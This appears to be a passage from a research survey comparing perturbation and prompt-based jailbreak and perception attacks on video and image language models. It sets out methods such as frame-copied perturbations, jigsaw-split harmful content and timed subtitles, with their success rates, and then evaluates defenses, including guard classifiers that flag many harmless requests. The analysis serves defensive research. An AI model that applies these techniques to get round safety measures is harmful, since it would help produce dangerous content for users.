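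Perturbing fewer frames did much less damage. GPT-4 also scored the quality of Video-ChatGPT's answers on a scale up to 5. Perturbing every frame lowered the average score from 2.10 to 0.88. When Li and colleagues perturbed only the 20% of frames with the most movement, the average was 1.54. It was 1.58 for a random 20%, so choosing frames by movement made almost no difference.

Huang and colleagues found a likely reason when they ran the same attack on Video-LLaMA, again with the weights, and counted how many of the eight frames it read were perturbed:

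| Share of the video's frames perturbed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed frames among the eight | 1.35 | 2.67 | 4.02 | 5.87 | 7.36 | 8.00 |
| Attack success rate | 23.1% | 28.5% | 34.3% | 41.0% | 58.4% | 64.1% |

Above the lowest setting, choosing frames by movement got about as many perturbed frames into the model as choosing at random would, because the model samples frames without regard to movement.

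The lower success rates overstate the damage. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful when a correct answer becomes wrong, but they ignore wrong answers that become correct. In another test, a perturbation made on VideoChat had a 20.7% success rate on Video-LLaMA, yet Video-LLaMA's overall accuracy was 54.1% with the attack and 53.8% without it. A rate of 23.1% on this model may therefore mean very little. Most of the real gain in attack success came as the last few clean frames were perturbed, which suggests that a model can often answer from a few intact frames.

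### Perturbing a video with an image model

Huang and colleagues' own attack, I2V-MLLM, doesn't require access to the target's weights or knowledge of how it samples frames. It uses an image model, BLIP-2, as the surrogate. The attack divides the video into short segments, optimizes a perturbation for the first frame of each, and copies that perturbation onto the segment's other frames, so every frame the target samples is perturbed.

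The loss moves the image's vectors away from their original values, both in the encoder and after the connector, and away from a text caption containing the right answer. The budget was again 16, and the goal was again a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues tested four open video models, each with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model:

| Target | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
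|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 34.7% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 26.1% | 63.1% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 17.1% | 74.9% |

The success rates averaged 58.0%, and the drop in accuracy confirms the effect is real. Without the copying step, the average was 32.7%. A more elaborate method that moved the perturbation along with objects in the scene reached only 42.7%. With a budget of 4 instead of 16, the average fell to 25.6%.

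Perturbations made on one video model and used on another did much worse. One made on Video-LLaMA left Chat-UniVi's accuracy at 58.9%. An image model may be a better surrogate because it gives the optimizer fewer model-specific ways of combining frames to exploit.

Attacks also seem to transfer better when the surrogate and target models share components. BLIP-2, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA all use a connector called a Q-Former. Replacing BLIP-2 as the surrogate with LLaVA, which has a simpler connector, lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points on VideoChat and 18 on Video-LLaMA, but by only 7 and 2 points on the other two models. Huang and colleagues credit the Q-Former's richer mixing of images and text, but similarity between surrogate and target fits the pattern at least as well.

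These results don't extend to harmful requests, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested on a small scale in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*. They repeated the universal jailbreak image that Qi and colleagues had optimized on MiniGPT-4 as a four-frame video and sent it to five other models. On VideoLLaMA2, the success rate was 21.6%, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary image. On the other four models, the rate stayed below 5% and within one percentage point of the ordinary image's. This matches the poor transfer of still jailbreak images, but nobody had optimized the perturbation for video.

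### Spreading a request over time

Prompt attacks on video mostly extend typographic attacks. In *VideoJail*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used video generators to amplify the harmful content of an image, and added text that directs the model to a request embedded in the video. They report average success rates of 96.5% on LLaVA-Video and 96.0% on Qwen2-VL. For closed models that check for harmful pictures, they cut the content up like a jigsaw puzzle and presented it through the video's changing frames, so that the model has to combine cues from different moments. This succeeded 92.1% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

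Wang and colleagues' attack shows the model several rewordings of one harmful request, each written in its own frame. From a larger set of candidates, it picks the four frames that an image encoder places closest to harmless requests on the same topic. They tested this on 2,000 requests with three open models and on 160 requests with two closed ones, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested FigStep, Gong and colleagues' still-image attack, and VideoJail-Pro, a version of Hu and colleagues' attack:

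| Input | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, one still image | 35.3% | 31.8% | 25.7% | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| FigStep, four identical frames | 36.0% | 34.1% | 29.4% | 28.1% | 15.6% |
| VideoJail-Pro | 0.3% | 2.1% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' four varied frames | 37.0% | 44.1% | 37.1% | 33.8% | 30.0% |

VideoJail-Pro did far worse in Wang and colleagues' tests than Hu and colleagues' results suggest. Wang and colleagues think some of the models were too bad at solving puzzles to follow the attack. The two studies also used different versions of Gemini, and Wang and colleagues cut off every answer at 200 tokens.

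The varied frames beat the still image on all five models, by 18 requests out of 160 on GPT-4.1 nano and 25 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the attack also changed the wording of the requests and the accompanying text. A test of what the video format added would need to send the same four frames as separate images with the same text. The size of the lead also depended on the judge. On Qwen2-VL, it was 12.3 percentage points with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and 6.5 with GPT-4o mini.

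Newer attacks make more use of timing. *TempJail* (2026) presents a dialogue and then a harmful request as subtitles, and optimizes when each line appears. On two sets of requests, it succeeded 70% and 72% of the time against GPT-5, and 90% and 94% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best earlier video attack in the same tests reached 20% and 16% against GPT-5. Spacing the subtitles evenly made the attack less effective. It remained highly effective when a white background replaced the generated scene, so the words and their timing account for most of its success. *SceneJail* (2026) instead exploits the scenario a video depicts.

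### The same content as still images

High success rates on video don't prove that video is the weak point, since the same words might work equally well in a picture. Kang and colleagues ran the most useful test. They made videos for 1,460 harmful requests, each with four generated clips of different scenes related to the request and the request itself written at the bottom. They then gave four open models the same frames as separate images, along with other variations:

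| Model | The same frames as images | Static video of the written request | One clip played four times | Four different clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5% | 67.5% | 63.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0% | 72.7% | 54.7% | 73.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.7% | 64.9% | 45.3% | 65.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 32.8% | 39.5% | 28.4% | 50.7% |

The attack succeeded 15 to 30 percentage points more often with the video than with its frames sent as images. This is good evidence that these models handle the two formats differently. Their safety training may have included few videos, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. The models may also process or compress video frames in a way that hides some of the harmful content. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

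Kang and colleagues conclude that varied scenes make a model more vulnerable. That holds for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Video-7B, but on the other two models a static video of the text did almost as well. The low rates for repeated clips are also hard to interpret. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a single clip succeeded 72.4% of the time when played once and 55.3% when played twice, while adding three different clips raised the rate by less than a point. Most of the gap between varied and repeated clips on this model therefore comes from repetition lowering the success rate, which the researchers don't explain.

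Wang and colleagues' results are less favorable to video. They turned six kinds of still image into videos of four identical frames and tested both versions on five models. Of the 30 comparisons, the video version did better in 15, worse in 13 and equally well in 2. FigStep did better as video on every model, but by only 9 requests out of 160 on GPT-4.1 nano and 2 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kang and colleagues also tested closed models, but only with video. Using five clips instead of one raised the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.3% to 41.3% but lowered it on GPT-5 mini from 26.2% to 23.3%. The advantage of video over still images of the same content is therefore well supported on a few small open models but has barely been tested on closed ones.

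### Whether time helps the gradient or the prompt

Video gives gradient attacks more numbers to adjust, which might seem to favor them. Forty frames have 40 times as many color values as one. In the linear model used earlier, a perturbation would have 40 times the effect if the average weight stayed the same.

A 40-frame clip has 40 times as many color values to perturb as a single image, but a model that averages its vectors over the frames gives each value one fortieth of the influence. Perturbing the whole clip therefore moves the score no further than perturbing one image would, and perturbing a fifth of the frames has a fifth of the effect. A model that keeps the frames' vectors separate may be more vulnerable, but white-box attacks on a single image already succeeded nearly every time on the open models in early studies, which leaves little room for improvement.

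The experiments on Video-LLaMA don't show whether extra input dimensions help an attack. Success rose with the number of perturbed frames, but the model always read up to eight frames, so the results measure the effect of perturbing a larger share of the input. Testing the effect of extra dimensions would require perturbing every sampled frame and varying how many frames the model reads.

An opposing argument is that video makes gradient attacks less effective and gives prompt attacks more opportunities. Its claim that frame sampling disrupts perturbations is only partly right, since Huang and colleagues got around the problem by copying perturbations across frames. File compression, which can also disrupt perturbed still images, could be a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues expect compression to weaken their attack, but they fed their videos directly to the models and didn't test its effect.

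An attack that aims for a particular reply needs a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the language model with thousands of extra vectors in its input. Perception attacks need less memory; Huang and colleagues needed only an image encoder and its connector, and ran their experiments on one GPU.

Frame sampling can also drop words from a prompt. If a subtitle stays on screen for half a second and the model reads one frame a second, it will miss the subtitle about half the time. But the attacker can leave the words up for longer. When Kang and colleagues raised the frame rate from four to eight a second, success rates with four clips changed by less than one percentage point on all four models they checked. Wang and colleagues laid their text over ordinary video, and it worked 33.1% of the time at 40% opacity, compared with 38.8% when fully opaque.

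The evidence favors prompts for jailbreaking closed models with video, though mostly because researchers have tested little else. Li et al. and Huang et al. sought wrong answers from early open models. Feature matching can make closed models misdescribe still images, and an attacker could apply it to video frame by frame, but that would still be a perception attack, not a jailbreak.

If a model takes video and sound together, an attacker could perturb both or put half of a request in each. The SOUNDBREAK attacks changed only the sound, while Li, Huang, Kang, Wang and their colleagues changed only the picture. Their results don't show whether a clean soundtrack would help a model notice a false picture, or whether attacking both at once would work better than attacking one.

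## Which defenses stop which attacks

Perturbations depend on exact pixel values or sound samples, so a defense that slightly alters those numbers can ruin them. The same defense can leave a prompt jailbreak intact because the jailbreak depends on meaning. A defense that checks for harmful meaning can detect the jailbreak but miss a perturbed photograph. In their survey of multimodal safety, Li and colleagues point out that defenders can no longer assume which type of input an attack will use.

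### Compressing, filtering and denoising images

The simplest defense changes every image before the model receives it. Halving an image's width merges neighboring pixels, so if a perturbation raised one pixel by 4 and lowered the next by 4, the two changes cancel. JPEG compression discards fine detail. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, and a learned denoiser uses a neural network to restore a clean picture.

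Jia and colleagues tested six such defenses against IAU-FOA, their transfer attack, and two earlier methods. They used 100 pairs of pictures and averaged the success rates over six closed models:

| Processing | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer color levels | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
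| ComDefend (learned) | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO (learned) | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression, which many services apply anyway, barely helped. DISCO, the strongest defense, cut M-Attack-v2's success rate by more than half but IAU-FOA's by less than a third. A perturbation that works on several different encoders probably depends less on exact pixel values than one that works on a single encoder.

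This experiment tested perception attacks and included no jailbreak images. Processing might damage jailbreak images more, because they depend more narrowly on one model. The experiment also measured only attack success, but a filter strong enough to damage a perturbation may blur small print that a user wants the model to read.

### Training the encoder on perturbed images

Adversarial training teaches a model to handle perturbed inputs by including them in its training. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied it to the encoder that LLaVA and many other models use. They kept the original encoder E₀ for reference and trained a copy E to minimize

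max ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each training image x, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that moves the image's vector furthest from its original value. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights to bring the vector back. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, a perturbation moved the dog image's vector from (4, −3) to (4, 3), a squared distance of 36. Training reduces that distance until the perturbed image's vector is near (4, −3) again.

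Ordinary images keep nearly the same vectors, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. An older method, TeCoA, instead trained the encoder to match perturbed images with the names of what they show, which distorted its vectors more.

The researchers put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and averaged its scores on two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks:

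| Encoder | Ordinary images | Attack with ε = 2 | Attack with ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained with ε = 4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained with ε = 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Robust CLIP, trained with ε = 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Under the stronger attack, the best encoder recovers about a third of LLaVA's normal performance. It does better against attacks designed to produce one particular false answer. Schlarmann and colleagues report that encoders trained with ε = 4 fully resisted such attacks when the image changes were too small to notice.

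The training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, especially on questions about text in pictures, where accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Accuracy on general questions fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) continues this work by using better text to guide the training.

Robust encoders mainly protect users from pictures doctored by a third party, because such an attacker wants the change to stay invisible. The transfer attacks in the previous table used a budget of 16, four times the largest budget in these tests. The defense isn't aimed at typographic attacks, which need no perturbation, although an encoder that recognizes text less accurately may weaken them slightly.

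### Checking requests and answers for harm

Reading the words in an image or transcribing a recording turns the attack back into text, which safety training covers best. A classifier can then check the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user receives it.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, built a toolbox of 13 attacks and 15 defenses. Five of the attacks use gradients, but the published defense results cover only four prompt attacks. One of these, HIMRD, splits a harmful request between image and text. The researchers ran 13 of the defenses on GPT-4o, including these seven:

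| Defense | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| CIDER: denoises the image and checks what changed | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| AdaShield-S: adds a safety instruction | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| ECSO: turns the image into text and asks again | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 4: classifies the request | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
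| QGuard: classifies the request | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3: classifies the answer | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% |
| MLLM-Protector: classifies and rewrites the answer | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The rates are lower than in most other studies because an answer had to be harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed to count as a success.

CIDER is built to detect perturbations, and it had almost no effect on FigStep or MML. It did stop most CS-DJ attacks, perhaps because it flags their crowded collages as abnormal.

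Converting the image to text halved MML's success rate but hardly affected FigStep's. Llama Guard 4 and QGuard both classify the request, but Llama Guard 4 let nearly every successful MML attack through, while QGuard stopped almost all of them. QGuard may be recognizing the puzzle-like format rather than the harm, in which case it would also block harmless puzzles. The results include only attack success rates, so they don't show whether this explanation is correct.

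A classifier that checks the model's answer doesn't need to detect how the attacker hid the request, so in principle it should stop jailbreaks of both kinds. In practice, MLLM-Protector stopped nearly all the MML attacks, but ShieldLM, another answer classifier, left their success rate at 56.3%. Answer classifiers can't be expected to stop perception attacks, because an answer that falsely reports a bicycle contains nothing harmful.

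Most perturbation jailbreaks, including those by Qi and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, leave the harmful request in plain typed text, where a classifier can check it without considering the image.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 15 models recognize harmful requests when acting as guards. On average, the guards caught 89% and 90% of the requests in two collections of harmful text, but only 78% of FigStep attacks and 43% of MML attacks. They caught 91% of ordinary spoken requests and 60% of jailbreaks in distorted speech. The lowest rate was 42%, for harmful videos without accompanying text. The collections contain no gradient-perturbed images, so they don't test whether the guards would still recognize a typed request with one attached.

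### Harmless requests that guards block

Guards can also flag safe requests. To measure this, Wang and colleagues paired harmless images, recordings and videos with harmless requests that used wording common in jailbreaks, such as asking for the steps of an activity shown in the picture. On average, the 15 guards flagged 46% of the image requests, 29% of the audio requests and 39% of the video requests.

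Individual guards make very different trade-offs:

| Guard | FigStep attacks caught | MML attacks caught | Harmless image requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 93% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77% | 9% | 3% |

MultiGuard's perfect detection rates are little evidence that it recognizes harmful content, because it also flagged 79% of image requests after the researchers had blanked out that content. OmniGuard-7B rarely flags ordinary users' requests but misses nearly all the disguised text.

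These false alarm rates are pessimistic by design, since few ordinary requests resemble jailbreaks as closely as the test requests do. On a standard set of image questions, the average rate was 17%, in large part because two poor guards flagged 93% of the questions. MiMo-V2.5 flagged only 1%.

Further training doesn't necessarily remove the trade-off between detecting jailbreaks and avoiding false alarms. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni to act as a guard raised its jailbreak detection score by 21.2 points out of 100 but lowered its reliability score by 12.4 points. The reliability score measures how well the model avoids false alarms on jailbreak-like wording and blanked-out inputs.

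### Training on internal representations

Circuit Breakers uses training to change the internal patterns that arise while a model produces harmful text, so that they no longer lead to a usable answer. The form of the request should therefore matter less. The training is also meant to preserve the patterns for harmless text.

Rando and colleagues applied the defense to Chameleon, training it only on text. They then attacked the model with optimized images, optimized text and the method that removes refusals by editing the model's activations:

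| Attack | Ordinary Chameleon | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Image for each request, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Image for each request, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| GCG string for each request | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Best universal image | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| Best universal GCG string | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Removing refusals | 81.3% | 5.0% |

The images made for individual requests failed even though the researchers optimized them on the defended model. The most successful universal image worked on 8 of the 80 requests (10.0%). These results are strong evidence that a defense learned from text can carry over to images, at least in a model that processes both in one sequence. The experiment included no typographic attacks, so it doesn't show whether the same training stops prompts written in pictures.

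With the one-hot images, the defended model refused 66.2% of requests and gave no harmful answers, so about a third of its responses were harmless but not refusals. Rando and colleagues note that Circuit Breakers often makes a model produce gibberish, and they did not count answers full of special characters as successful attacks. All 80 requests were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the defense disrupts ordinary conversations.

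The same study shows why perplexity filters, a common text defense, would miss adversarial images. These filters reject text with high perplexity, meaning that the model assigns its tokens low probability. The GCG strings for individual requests raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51, while the corresponding images lowered it by 1.14 to 1.21 compared with ordinary images.

### The same defenses against both families

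*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four defenses on six open models. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe examples with images. JailGuard rotates the image at random and checks whether the resulting answers disagree. CIDER denoises the image and refuses if the image's similarity to the text falls too low. AdaShield-A adds a safety instruction refined with the help of another language model.

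The table gives average success rates. The first three attacks rely on visible content, though HADES also includes an optimized image. The last three rely on perturbations.

| Attack | No defense | VLGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1% | 8.5% | 12.0% | not tested | 0.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2% | 7.5% | 11.7% | not tested | 2.0% |
| HADES | 26.4% | 2.9% | 16.3% | not tested | 2.8% |
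| Universal image, ε = 16 | 36.5% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 4.3% | not tested |
| Universal image, ε = 64 | 36.6% | 3.6% | 26.5% | 12.0% | not tested |
| Niu and colleagues' image | 42.1% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 2.7% | not tested |

VLGuard did well against both families of attack, although the results cover only four of the six models. It stopped every prompt attack on the two LLaVA models, but on Qwen-VL it lowered FigStep's success rate only from 42% to 33%. Training each model took less than two hours on two GPUs.

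On average, the two universal perturbed images did little to weaken refusals. Harmful typed requests succeeded 39.9% of the time with a blank image, more often than with either universal image. The defenses were therefore mostly stopping requests that the models would have answered anyway.

InstructBLIP provides a better test. Attacks on it succeeded 10.5% of the time with a blank image, but 38% to 48% of the time with the universal images and Niu and colleagues' image. CIDER cut those rates to 5% or less, which is good evidence that it can stop perturbations that do weaken a model's refusals.

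Weng and colleagues measured how the defenses affect normal use by scoring answers to MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images, rather than by counting refusals. CIDER lowered the six models' average score from 29.8 to 19.4 out of 100, and JailGuard lowered it to 18.4. The researchers suggest that both mistake many clean images for attacks. AdaShield-A left the average almost unchanged at 29.5 but halved LLaVA-1.5's score. VLGuard also left the average of its four models almost unchanged, probably helped by the 5,000 ordinary examples the researchers mixed into its training.

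CIDER therefore stops perturbations but has major drawbacks, and it does little against most written prompts, as the GPT-4o results show. VLGuard is the only defense in *MMJ-Bench* that worked well against both types of attack with only minor drawbacks, but the models it protected there are now old.

### Limiting repeated queries

A provider can limit how many similar requests an account sends, or block an account after repeated refusals. Both measures hinder attacks that need many answers from the target model, such as Best-of-N and gradient estimation.

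Transfer attacks give such limits little to act on. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, compared two versions of a perception attack. One never contacts the target while preparing the image, and the other sends it 121 queries per image to learn which regions matter most:

| Target | No queries | 121 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% |
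| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

Even a limit that prevented all 121 queries would have lowered the success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points. The threshold for success was looser than in the IAU-FOA tests, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable, but the columns can still be compared with each other. A query limit also doesn't stop a prompt that works on the first try.

### Which family has more room

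Nasr and colleagues argue that defenses look strong only until attackers adapt to them. They broke 12 published defenses, including Circuit Breakers, with success rates above 90% for most. But they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they tested whether each defense could be broken rather than how hard it was to break. A defense that makes an attack much harder can still stop people with little skill or money.

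Today's defenses are weaker against prompt jailbreaks than against perturbation jailbreaks. A perturbation jailbreak usually leaves the harmful request in plain text, where classifiers and safety training work best, and image processing may damage the perturbation. Prompt attacks can disguise the request, and guards often miss the disguise or catch it only by blocking many harmless requests too. A defense that stops one prompt attack may not stop others, as the results for MML and CS-DJ on Claude Opus 4.7 suggest. But perturbation jailbreaks rarely transfer to closed models anyway, so defenses only partly explain their poor record there.

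Defenses are less effective against perturbations in perception attacks. A classifier detects nothing harmful in the altered photograph or the false description, and IAU-FOA still succeeded 58.7% of the time against the best image processing that Jia and colleagues tested. Robust encoders address the problem more directly, but the evidence for them covers much smaller changes, and they make a model worse at reading ordinary pictures.
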